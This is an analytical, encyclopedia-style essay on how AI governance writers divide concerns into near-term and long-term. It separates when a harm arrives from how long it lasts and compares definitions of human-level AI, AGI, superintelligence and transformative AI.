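# Long-term AI concerns: AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence in AI governance

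## How AI concerns came to be divided into near-term and long-term

AI governance is the set of norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence, and also the study of them. Philosophers, computer scientists, lawyers, economists and political scientists work in the field. Its problems range from biased risk scores that judges use in bail hearings to the possibility that machines will one day escape human control. Writers have long divided these problems into near-term and long-term.

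The long-term group has mostly concerned AI more capable than anything that existed at the time of writing. Four names for such AI recur:

- Human-level AI can do roughly everything a human can do intellectually.
- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) performs at or above human level across a wide range of cognitive tasks, though definitions vary.
- Superintelligence greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains.
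- Transformative AI changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, whatever its design.

Researchers contrast all of these with narrow AI, which handles one application such as translation or image recognition.

### From Good's paper to the AAAI panel

In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", a definition reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. The paper begins by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early, although people remember it for the warning that comes later. Good thought that ultraintelligent machines could improve themselves in an "intelligence explosion" and leave human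 minds far behind. The first one would be "the last invention that man need ever make", but only if it was docile enough to explain how people could control it.

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2018) of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, gives a short history of the split in AI research. He writes that early researchers such as Good and Marvin Minsky expected machines to reach human-level thinking soon. Those predictions failed, and in the muted period that followed, known as the "AI winter", most researchers gave up on general intelligence and built narrow systems. Mainstream researchers came to equate AI with narrow AI and to reject grander talk, partly because they feared for their respectability. The machine Good had described now seemed far off, but its expected effects had not changed.

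In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, began a study called the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. Eric Horvitz, then the society's president, and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired it. The charge that AAAI published covered the prospect of computers with human-level or greater abilities and the fear that humans might lose control of them, and it cited Good on the intelligence explosion. The charge already used "long term" in two senses. In one passage, it means the period in which much more competent machines might arrive. In another, which asks the panel to consider steps that would "enhance long-term societal outcomes", it refers to how things turn out for society rather than when the machines arrive.

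The panel divided its work among three teams. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) says they covered the near term, "more speculative long-term outcomes" and legal and ethical challenges. The members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, a site that recalled the 1975 meeting there on recombinant DNA. The chairs qualified the comparison, noting that the biologists had met during a moratorium in a fast-moving field, whereas AI scientists openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

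According to the interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the panelists doubted that an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control was coming. They saw value in research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study its likelihood. But the team on long-term fears suggested telling the public how improbable the radical outcomes were and turning attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

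The shorter-term team looked at privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning, and smooth transitions between automated and human control. It also worried that criminals or hostile governments might build AI into malware, though to the chairs' knowledge nobody had yet done so. Even in 2009, then, "shorter-term" meant something closer to "near enough to work on" than "already happening".

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later slide talk, Selman recalled that the panel had felt "no high urgency" and had found the warnings from outside the field alarmist. Five years after the panel, a good fraction of AI researchers thought differently, mainly, Selman said, because machine perception was finally starting to work.

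### The label enters policy, 2014 to 2017

Baum names two developments that sharpened the division in the mid-2010s. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, greatly improved several AI systems. These improvements brought AI into medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, and made predictions of far more capable machines easier to believe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and public comments from celebrities also drew wide attention to the possibility of catastrophe. As a result, interest in near-term and long-term problems grew together. In 2015 a prominent set of research priorities for AI listed short-term and long-term questions separately, and its introduction cited the AAAI panel as a precedent.

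In the summer of 2016 the White House co-hosted a series of public workshops on AI. Ariel Conn covered them for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. In *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, Conn (2016) reported that many speakers, especially at the first event, wanted to focus on short-term concerns. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who had been a member of the AAAI panel, opened by arguing that there was ample time to deal with AGI later and that jobs and privacy should come first. When an audience member pressed the point, Etzioni conceded that increasingly complex software would behave in unexpected ways. In *Transcript*, the text of a podcast, Conn (2016) remarked that at the four workshops she watched, researchers had been adamant that the talks should cover only short-term issues.

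The workshops contributed to the National Science and Technology Council's report that October, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, quote the report as referring to "long-term concerns of AGI" and observe that this treats the two ideas as one. The report's actual wording is "long-term concerns about super-intelligent General AI". The misquotation closely matches, and probably comes from, a line in Conn's June 2016 article that Baum also quotes.

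In the report itself, "long-term" and AGI did not mean quite the same thing. The council used "General AI" for a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, and it associated the fear of losing control with machines far more capable than that. When it wrote of the "long-term societal and ethical questions" that advances in AI would raise as the field matured, it did not mention superintelligence.

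The council concluded that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not fears about superintelligence were justified. It thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to tackle the security, privacy and safety problems already visible while also funding research on longer-term capabilities. This argument is reasonable if there is plenty of time, and the council believed there was. It agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that General AI was at least decades away. It hedged by recommending that officials watch for milestones. Researchers at the workshops had suggested a few, including a robot that could do the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person could, and a single method that could do work that had previously required several methods.

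The next document to use the label was a list of 23 principles from a 2017 meeting, again at Asilomar. The Future of Life Institute publishes the list, and the last five principles appear under the heading "Longer-term Issues". They advise against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI and call for planning in proportion to the expected impact of "catastrophic or existential risks" (an existential risk threatens human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects). They also call for strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves, and the final principle concerns superintelligence and the common good. None of the five gives a date, and "longer-term" seems to refer to both the power of the system and the size of what is at stake.

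### Two lists and two camps

By the end of the decade, each group had a fairly standard set of examples. Prunkl and Whittlestone list the near-term ones as data privacy, algorithmic bias, self-driving car accidents and the ethics of autonomous weapons. These problems are concrete and fairly well understood, and they come from narrow systems built with recent machine learning. The long-term examples are AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence, along with the effects of transformative AI on international security, the balance of power and races between rivals to build it.

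AI races are hard to classify as near-term or long-term. The Asilomar principle against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons is number 18, immediately before the "Longer-term Issues" heading, while a race between states toward transformative AI usually counts as long-term. The two races involve different technologies, but the problem in both is that rivals hurry, and they could start hurrying well before the most advanced systems exist.

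The labels soon applied to people as well as problems. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) described one group of experts who wanted immediate action on superintelligence, even if it was decades or centuries away, and another who dismissed the fear as speculative and premature. In the 2018 paper, Baum named them futurists and presentists. Futurists think attention should go to the potential for radically transformative AI, while presentists think it should go to AI that already exists or soon will.

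Baum finds two very different motives among the futurists. Some are scientists who want to build a general intelligence because that has long been their field's great ambition, and who accept that the work may have little practical use for years. Others start from ethics. If every human life counts equally, including the lives of people not yet born, then the future matters enormously, because far more people may live in it than are alive now. For these futurists, anything that could change the course of civilization outweighs almost everything else, even if it is unlikely and centuries away, because its effects would last so long.

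Baum describes presentists as mostly people who like to work on real systems. They see speculation about advanced AI as untestable and therefore outside normal science, and they remember the cycles of hype and disappointment that ended in the AI winter. Andrew Ng, another member of the AAAI panel, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Some presentists care mainly about the technology. Those who consider its social effects focus on bias, jobs or safety, and they find officials receptive because politics also tends to favor the near term. Baum finds it ironic that the belief that all people count equally leads some to fight racial bias in today's algorithms and others to pass over it in favor of the far future.

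Baum based this account on reading, observation and conversations with both sides, not on a survey. Baum also called the division a generalization, since some experts accept both claims. The account is better evidence of what the arguments were than of how many people held each view.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) described a debate split between "two seemingly separate communities of researchers". The short-term issues are immediate or imminent, such as privacy and bias, while the longer-term ones are "less certain", such as the risks of AI with broad superhuman capabilities. They considered this divide a mistake and thought the problems had many connections.

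### Distant or long-lasting?

Definitions of near-term and long-term AI concerns differ. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of Baum's paper, defines near-term AI by date, as AI that exists or could be built within a few years, but long-term AI largely by ability, as AI that could equal or exceed human cognition. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh contrast what is immediate with what is uncertain. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* contrasts existing and imminent applications with the existential risks of human-level AI, which adds severity to the distinction. Prunkl and Whittlestone note that talk of long-term concerns may have begun with superintelligence but has since widened to include problems with long-lasting consequences,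 whether or not they arise far in the future.

Calling an AI concern "long-term" can therefore mean that it is distant, so that people expect it to arise far in the future, or that it is long-lasting, so that its consequences would persist for generations, whenever they begin. A concern can be one without the other. A fault in a household robot of the 2080s that engineers repair in a week would be distant but brief. If a government used today's surveillance tools to make itself impossible to remove, that would be a present problem with effects that might outlive everyone now alive. Good expected his ultraintelligent machine to arrive soon, and he also thought it would be the last thing people ever needed to invent.

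For decades, people could leave it vague whether "long-term" meant far off or long-lasting, because the machines that might change the world permanently were also, by most accounts, a long way off. That is much harder in late 2026, when leading developers speak of AGI within a few years. If they are right, AGI is no longer a distant concern, though its consequences could still last for generations. Officials who set it aside in 2016 because it was decades away would no longer have that reason to do so.

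## The different things "long-term" can mean

The label "long-term" covers several distinctions, including the one between a distant concern and a long-lasting one. In a 2020 paper, Prunkl and Whittlestone collected other researchers' definitions and worked out what each one measured. They found that some definitions used one criterion for "near-term" and a different one for "long-term".

### What the definitions measure

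Miles Brundage's career guide, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (2017), called an issue short-term if society is grappling with it today, such as liability for driverless cars, small-scale job losses, algorithmic bias and increasingly automated surveillance. Long-term issues were those that arise only when AI is much more advanced, or that become much bigger then, especially if progress is fast. The guide therefore defined short-term issues by date and long-term issues by AI's level of technical ability.

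These definitions overlap and leave a gap. Automated surveillance counts as short-term because governments use it now, but also as long-term if better AI would make it far more pervasive. A problem that today's systems will cause only after fifteen years of use is neither, because society is not grappling with it yet and it does not depend on more advanced AI.

Brundage added that long-term issues would have "very long-lasting consequences". Prunkl and Whittlestone left that sentence out of their comparison, so none of the definitions they quote mentions how long consequences last, even though they list duration as one of the things people confuse when they use the label.

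The other definitions also mix different criteria. Edward Parson and colleagues, whom Prunkl and Whittlestone quote, described near-term concerns as those that come from existing or imminent applications of AI, and long-term ones as the existential risks of extreme advances. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's phrase about "less certain" concerns, from *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, as describing both how far ahead the impacts lie and how well people understand them. They treat Baum's wording as purely about capabilities, although "existing and near-term AI" refers to a date as much as to an ability.

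From this comparison they list five things that the labels run together:

- when an issue arises
- what technical capabilities it involves
- how well people understand it
- how high the stakes are and how many people it affects
- how long its consequences last

They argue that, in practice, each label refers to a cluster of features. "Near-term" suggests current systems, an early date and mostly immediate consequences of any severity. "Long-term" suggests great advances in AI, a late date and severe, lasting consequences.

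The clusters hide people's reasons for choosing what to work on. One researcher may work on current AI because people alive today should come first, another because advanced AI seems too far off or too hard to predict, and a third because today's problems seem as serious as any future ones. News that AGI was close would give someone who had thought it too far off much more reason to change topic than someone who puts living people first, unless AGI also threatened people alive today. The clusters also lead opponents to talk past each other. For example, Etzioni answered Bostrom's warning about superintelligence with a survey of when experts expected it, but the warning did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon.

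### Four dimensions and a plot

Prunkl and Whittlestone replace the two labels with four dimensions along which research priorities differ:

- **Capabilities:** whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether to study immediate effects on society or possible effects much further into the future.
- **Certainty:** whether to study effects that people understand fairly well or more speculative ones.
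- **Extremity:** whether to study effects of every size or to give priority to very large ones.

Prunkl and Whittlestone regard capabilities and impacts as two interpretations of "long-term", because both relate to time. Certainty and extremity are more like motives. Some researchers want a problem solid enough to make progress on, and some want to prevent the worst outcomes. Doing both is hard because the largest effects tend to be the most speculative, and they suggest that this tension may be a central cause of the divide between the two camps.

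All four dimensions are matters of degree. AI can improve a great deal before it nears AGI, and the intermediate systems will cause their own problems. Impacts can also be medium-term, such as how an industry might look in five to ten years if current trends continue. Some problems have fairly high stakes and still rest on observable trends, so researchers don't have to choose between studying what is certain and studying what is extreme.

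The University of Cambridge essay on the labels "near-term" and "long-term" gives a practical reason to work on the period between them. Research on present problems tends to be reactive. Algorithmic bias, for example, became widely recognized only after well-publicized failures, including racial bias in the algorithms that rate people for parole. Research on human-level AI is so abstract that it is hard to say what anyone should do now. The essay connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on and hard to change later. It recommends looking five to fifteen years ahead, a period that neither label names, when effects are close enough to prepare for but not yet entrenched.

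Prunkl and Whittlestone then place research groups on a plot of capabilities against impacts. The horizontal axis runs from current systems on the left to much more advanced ones on the right, and the vertical axis runs from immediate impacts at the bottom to far-future ones at the top. The AI Now Institute at New York University is in the bottom left corner. The Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, stretches across the top because it studied far-reaching impacts of both current and advanced systems. Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence covers much more of the plot.

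They place most of their own work in the upper left, which covers the medium- to long-term impacts of AI that exists or is fairly close. They chose this area mainly because other researchers had neglected it. The old labels may help explain the neglect, since work that starts from near-term systems and ends with long-term consequences belongs to neither camp.

Placing an issue on the plot still takes judgment. Someone who puts "AI undermines democracy" near the top has assumed the damage would last. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept this and hope people will argue about the placements.

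### Date and duration on one axis

The vertical axis has a more serious problem, because it combines when an issue arises with how long its consequences last. Prunkl and Whittlestone listed these separately among five things that the labels confuse, but merged them into one "impacts" dimension when they reduced the five to four. They use the same scale for what an industry will look like in ten years, which is a question about when an effect appears, and for whether biased algorithms could make inequality irreversible, which is a question about how long an effect lasts.

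A little notation makes the difference exact. Suppose that an effect begins *b* years from now and lasts for *d* years. People will be living with it in year *T* if

*b* ≤ *T* < *b* + *d*.

If *T* is 100, an effect that begins in year 100 and lasts one year meets the condition, and so does one that begins next year and lasts two centuries. Both are impacts "much further into the future", but the first is distant and brief, while the second is close and long-lasting. Whether a concern is distant depends only on when the effect begins (*b*), and whether it is long-lasting depends only on the effect's duration (*d*). Knowing that people will feel an effect in a hundred years does not show whether it is distant or long-lasting.

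An impact's position on the plot depends on whether the vertical axis shows when it starts or how long it lasts. A dictatorship that takes power next year and rules for three centuries would be near the bottom by starting date, and a financial crash that begins in 2090 and ends in 2092 would be near the top. Their positions would be reversed if the axis showed duration. The lower right corner would then hold every brief problem that advanced AI might cause, whereas with starting dates it stays empty for as long as advanced AI is far away, because a system cannot have effects before it exists.

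The horizontal axis has a similar problem. Prunkl and Whittlestone say that capabilities refer "in some sense to time horizons", but what a system can do is separate from when it arrives. An AGI would have the same abilities whether it arrived in 2028 or 2080.

### Four cases

It is clearer to rate a concern separately on the kind of system, when it arrives, how long the consequences last, their certainty and their severity. Certainty means how well people understand the problem and can predict it, and severity means how many people it affects and how badly it affects them while it lasts. The table gives rough ratings for four invented cases.

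| Case | System | Arrival date | Duration | Certainty | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A benefits algorithm makes an error, and officials correct it within months | Narrow AI | Already here | Months | High | Serious for those who lose payments, small for society |
| A regime uses present surveillance tools to keep itself in power | Narrow AI | Already here | Possibly generations | Mixed: the tools exist, but how long the regime would last is unknown | Very high for everyone under its rule |
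| A future AGI causes a market crash, and governments repair the damage in two years | AGI | Future, date disputed | Two years | Low | High, possibly worldwide |
| Superintelligence causes human extinction | Superintelligence | Future, date disputed | Permanent | Low, and experts disagree | The highest possible |

The harm can begin long after the system arrives. A hiring tool, for example, might take decades to change who enters a profession. For the four cases here, the simplest assumption is that the harm begins soon after people start using the system for the relevant purpose.

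The benefits error fits the usual idea of a near-term concern in every column, and extinction fits the usual idea of a long-term one, so people who have these examples in mind never need to say which column they mean. They do need to say so for the surveillance regime and the market crash. Brundage's guide lists automated surveillance as a short-term issue, yet the regime could have the long-lasting consequences that the guide associates with long-term issues. The crash is long-term by Brundage's test of capability, but it is over in two years. In the terms used here, the regime is long-lasting but not distant, and the crash is distant only if AGI is distant.

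The surveillance case matters most to the argument because, if present systems could not have lasting effects, there would be less need to distinguish how long effects last from what kind of system causes them. Brundage thought that most policy decisions about narrow AI were unlikely to have extremely long-lasting implications in themselves. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI can contribute to existential risk without any hypothetical future capabilities. In *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a 2023 literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas reports a view that existing surveillance systems may be enough to help "digital authoritarianism" rise. The Cambridge essay warns that biased algorithms, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could together lock in much more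 extreme global inequality.

These are arguments that lasting harm from present systems is possible, but they do not establish how long it would last. Helping an authoritarian government to rise is a much smaller effect than keeping one in power for centuries. Still, Brundage wrote only about most decisions, and a few decisions about today's AI could have very long-lasting effects even if most do not.

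The essay *possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* uses "attractor states" to explain how an early start and a long duration can go together. These are conditions that tend to persist for a very long time once the world enters them, and the world could enter some of them in the near future. To influence the far future, a person would need to judge which lasting states are within reach now and how to move toward or away from them, but would not have to forecast the events of later centuries in detail. That judgment may also be difficult, because it includes predicting whether a state will last.

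Severity and duration should also be assessed separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that it is easier to show that AI could cause severe disruption than that it could cause extinction or some other permanent catastrophe. A market crash might ruin millions of people and still have no effects a generation later. The paper also describes permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its future and any realistic way of regaining it. People might remain alive and even prosperous, so a scale that measured only death and poverty would miss this outcome, whose main feature is its irreversibility. The term "existential risk" tends to blur severity and duration because it covers only outcomes that are both drastic and permanent.

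Readers can easily confuse the certainty column with the arrival date. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts the reasoning of people who have spoken about AI risk into chains of argument. One group of five speakers ranked threats such as climate change and nuclear weapons above an AI takeover, and the paper's summary of their reasons calls takeover scenarios "speculative, distant, or physically constrained by comparison". Five speakers are too few to show how common the argument is, but the wording is familiar. That an event is distant and that it is speculative are different reasons for doubt. Astronomers can predict an eclipse in 2100 to within minutes, but nobody can say whether a surveillance state founded this year will last a decade.

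### How later authors have used the term

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) uses "long-term impacts" for effects that many future generations would feel, not only the present generation or the next. "Long-term" here means long-lasting, and it leaves open what kind of AI is involved and when it arrives.

In a footnote, Clarke and Whittlestone define the far future as everything after some surprisingly distant time, "say, 100 years", counted from the decision to develop or deploy an AI technology. A system that a company releases today and an AGI that a government deploys in 2050 are therefore both judged by the effects that remain a century after the decision. The footnote alone would also include a brief effect that began in year 101, but the definition excludes it by requiring that many generations feel the effect.

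Maas made a similar choice in a series of posts that began in 2022. The series defines long-term AI governance as studying and shaping the norms, laws and institutions that affect existing and future AI, so that outcomes for society are good into the long-term future. A rule for today's face recognition could qualify if its benefits lasted. But the introduction to the series is now titled *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, though its text still refers to "Long-term AI Governance". Maas also writes there that the field aims to shape advanced AI, which again defines it partly by the kind of system.

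Maas's later review shows how hard it is to keep these senses apart. The Institute for Law & AI lists the same definition, word for word, under both "transformative AI governance" and "long-term AI governance". Under this definition, the field covers "long-term AI", nearer-term AI that could affect the long-term future, and governance activities in both the near term and the long term. "Long-term" describes a kind of system in the first phrase, the period that people hope to influence in the second, and the time at which they act in the third. Maas's own term in the review is "advanced AI governance". Its definition is close to that of the 2022 series, but it refers to helping the world choose advanced AI's role and manage the transition, rather than to the long-term future.

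Other writers define the field by motive. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at the foundation Open Philanthropy, considered "longtermist AI governance" the more precise name for this work, but sometimes used "transformative AI governance" because it sounded more concrete. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the far future is a key moral priority. Sam Clarke's *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (2022) likewise defines the field as AI governance work motivated by concern for AI's very long-term impacts. Clarke adds that it overlaps significantly with work on transformative AI.

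A person's motive is a poor guide to what kind of problem they are working on. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post objected that people who care mostly about the present also want to prevent extinction, because "everyone dying is really bad", and added that when AI will arrive is a separate question from longtermism. Another commenter replied that this argument holds only if the risk is high. If the chance of extinction is one in 10,000 per year, humanity can expect to last about 10,000 years, and the danger hardly shortens the life expectancy of anyone alive today. Longtermists and others may therefore agree about a large risk of extinction but disagree about a small one, even though the outcome is equally permanent.

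AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of automated systems, distinguishes AI's lasting consequences from AGI. A person could reject every forecast of AGI and still worry about what today's systems will do to later generations. In *AGI and longtermist abstractions*, the group says it works on present and near-future challenges, takes long-term risks seriously and rejects AGI as the sole focus. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes AGI and superintelligence as hypothetical and warns against treating them as inevitable.

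Recent writing still confuses how far off a harm is with how long its effects last. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) introduces longtermism as a view about the long-term future and reports that many longtermists consider AI the leading source of existential risk in this century. It then describes part of what is at stake as the priority of "immediate versus distant harms" from AI. But on these longtermists' view, the catastrophe itself could come within decades, and its long-term effect would be the loss of all the generations that would have followed.

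### The case for keeping the label

Brundage admitted that the line between short-term and long-term was "not very solid" but thought it useful as a first approximation. The distinction matched the common view in 2017 that human-level AI was unlikely to come very soon and that, if it arrived, it would change society for a very long time. When a late date, an advanced system and lasting consequences usually occur together, one word can stand for all three. The label also gave people a name for a gap in research they wanted to fill. Brundage estimated that less than 10 percent of AI policy work dealt specifically with highly capable future systems.

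Prunkl and Whittlestone partly agree. They accept that researchers need ways to divide up such a broad field, and they note that their four dimensions are not fully independent. For example, a researcher who looks for the largest possible impacts may have to work on more speculative questions.

This shorthand is unreliable because it depends on a forecast. Brundage warned that the long-term issues might arise sooner than many expected, and that the most severe economic problems might take longer to appear than the safety problems. In that case, a "long-term" danger would arrive before the worst form of a "short-term" problem, and the labels would be misleading about which to prepare for first.

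Prunkl and Whittlestone ask researchers who keep using the words to say whether they mean long-term impacts or more advanced capabilities, and to be open about their assumptions. The advice is good but does not go quite far enough, since a writer could follow it by announcing a study of "long-term impacts" and still mean either distant or long-lasting ones. The writer would also have to say when the impacts are likely to begin and how long they are likely to last.

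The term "long-term" does little harm as the name of a research program or a conference session, but it misleads when people use it to draw conclusions. An official might assume that the effects of police face recognition will pass because it is a "near-term" issue, without evidence about how long the effects of surveillance last. Another might assume that plans for AGI can wait because AGI is a "long-term" issue, without evidence about when AGI will arrive and how much time preparation takes.

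## The AI systems in question: human-level AI, AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI

Writers who call a concern long-term usually have a kind of AI in mind, and the term they choose for that AI determines which concerns they include. A writer who counts anything that would follow from AGI as long-term would include a two-year market crash caused by an AGI, but not a lasting dictatorship that relies on today's surveillance tools. A writer who starts from transformative AI might include the dictatorship and leave out the crash. The surveillance tools could qualify because they changed society permanently, even though they aren't generally intelligent, while a crash with no lasting effects would not. A writer who starts from superintelligence would leave out both.

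### Four kinds of definition

Maas's 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. Maas notes that people define AI for different reasons. Engineers want to agree on what they are building, social scientists want to study its effects, and regulators need to specify what a rule covers. A definition that suits one purpose may fail at another, and in regulation such failures have serious consequences. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", initially defined as those capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so fast that officials had to change the threshold six times within a decade. The Outer Space Treaty banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", but the Soviet Union developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, putting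 them in orbit.

Maas sorts definitions of advanced AI into four groups, by whether they describe its form, the path developers take to reach it, its impact on society or its critical capabilities.

Human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence are mostly defined by form, meaning what the finished system would be like. Officials and voters already know these terms, and leading developers use them to describe their own goals. A rule that relied on them would not go out of date when engineers changed their methods. But it is hard to decide whether a particular system qualifies, because people use the terms inconsistently and experts dispute the tests. Some officials also delay acting on anything that sounds like science fiction. Maas adds that a government waiting for AGI could miss serious dangers from systems that are not fully general, since people tend to think of "real AGI" as close but not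 yet here, whatever machines can already do.

Definitions by path specify how advanced AI would be developed. Maas distinguishes at least eleven paths, from simulating a brain in fine detail to training existing kinds of model with ever more computing power. One definition of a "frontier" model, for example, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in training. This is useful to regulators because a developer can work out in advance whether a planned model will cross the threshold. The path also suggests which policies would work. Controls on computing power make sense if scale is what matters, while brain–computer interfaces would raise medical questions about consent and privacy. But the number of operations is only a proxy for the abilities that people worry about, and if someone finds a way to reach those abilities with less computing power, the threshold won't cover it.

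Transformative AI is the main example of a term defined by impact. Such a definition starts from what the public cares about and lets researchers compare AI with electricity or the steam engine. It is hard to use in a regulation, however, because nobody can be sure a technology has transformed society until people have used it widely. The comparisons can also mislead if AI turns out to be unlike earlier technologies.

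The fourth approach focuses on particular things a system can do. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) give several examples in *A Definition of AGI*. "Pandemic AI" could engineer new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, "Cyberwarfare AI" could carry out sophisticated attacks on power grids and financial systems, and "Recursive AI" could do all the research needed to create better AI without human help. They note that such systems could arrive before or after AGI. Maas thinks this approach may be the most promising for regulators because it concentrates on the points in AI development that matter most. Regulators still have to guess which dangers to list, and experts disagree about how to test for them before a model is in use.

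### What the main terms mean

In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed a practical "employment test" for human-level AI, to replace Alan Turing's test of whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) quotes Nilsson's view that such systems should be able to perform "the tasks for which humans get paid". A system would pass if it had the potential to automate economically important jobs completely, even if it had not yet replaced any workers.

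Another definition of human-level AI in Maas's list distinguishes a machine that can match a human at any cost and speed from one that also costs no more than a person. An expensive machine might change science or warfare, but it would affect ordinary wages much less than a cheap one.

The term AGI dates from the 1990s. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and could do almost anything that would otherwise need human intelligence, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). In 2001 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently coined it for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

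OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems must act largely on their own and do better than people. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares this with Google DeepMind's definition, AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". DeepMind's definition sets a lower standard of performance and leaves out both autonomy and economic value. Fletcher and Khan point out that none of these company definitions specifies which humans to use for comparison, who could be the best person at each task, an average person or someone picked at random.

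Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic definitions of AGI because narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also generate billions of dollars. They define an AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Physical skills do not count, so a system could be an AGI in their sense and still be unable to do paid physical work such as laying bricks or changing a dressing.

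Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as one that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" across "virtually all domains of interest". He does not say how much "greatly" is, and "virtually" allows for a few exceptions. An earlier version of the definition compared the machine with "the best human brains" and required it to be much smarter in fields including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A superintelligence would make few mistakes that any human specialist could catch, while an AGI might still make some that a good specialist would notice.

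The term "transformative AI" describes AI by its effects rather than its intelligence. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defined it as potential future AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". One powerful system could do this, and so could many narrow ones together. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, proposed a more measurable definition based on a tenfold acceleration of world economic growth, assuming that people would use the software everywhere it was profitable. The drawback is that this definition excludes software that kills everyone, which would easily meet Karnofsky's definition but would not raise economic growth.

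Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone distinguish three levels of transformative change. Narrowly transformative AI could lead to practically irreversible change in one area, such as warfare. Transformative AI could lead to practically irreversible change broad enough to affect most important aspects of life and society. Radically transformative AI could do this and also radically change the measures of human progress and well-being, or reverse trends previously thought irreversible. Only this last level is equivalent to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky's "transformative AI" is therefore closest to their "radically transformative AI", and a reader cannot tell from the word "transformative" alone how large a change a writer means.

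Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's grades also make duration part of the definition. Karnofsky's definition is about the size of the transition, though the industrial revolution did prove lasting. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count AI as transformative only if the change would be practically irreversible. Concerns about transformative AI in their sense are therefore concerns about lasting effects by definition, however sophisticated the AI is and whenever it arrives. But people must judge how long the effects would last before they can use the term, so calling an AI transformative is not evidence that its effects would last.

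### Attempts to measure AGI

The best-known scale for AGI comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate a system by how well it performs and by how general it is. They treat autonomy separately. After a Level 0 for things that are not AI at all, the performance levels are:

- **Level 1, Emerging:** equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human
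- **Level 2, Competent:** at least as good as the median skilled adult
- **Level 3, Expert:** at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- **Level 4, Virtuoso:** at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults
- **Level 5, Superhuman:** better than all humans

A narrow system has to reach a given level only in its own domain, so AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is a Virtuoso Narrow AI. A general system has to reach the level across most tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) reports that the AI of about 2024 had reached only Emerging AGI by this standard. One of the six principles behind the scale, as listed by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is to judge a system by its potential and not its deployment. An AGI could therefore be recognized in a laboratory before it had any effect on society, whereas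 transformative AI could not.

The comparison with skilled adults makes Competent AGI harder to reach than it sounds. If each task's comparison group is people skilled at that task, hardly any individual would be Competent across most tasks, because few people are as good as the average lawyer, translator and programmer at once. The scale's treatment of generality is much cruder. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that the scale allows only "narrow" and "general". They propose five grades, based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters.

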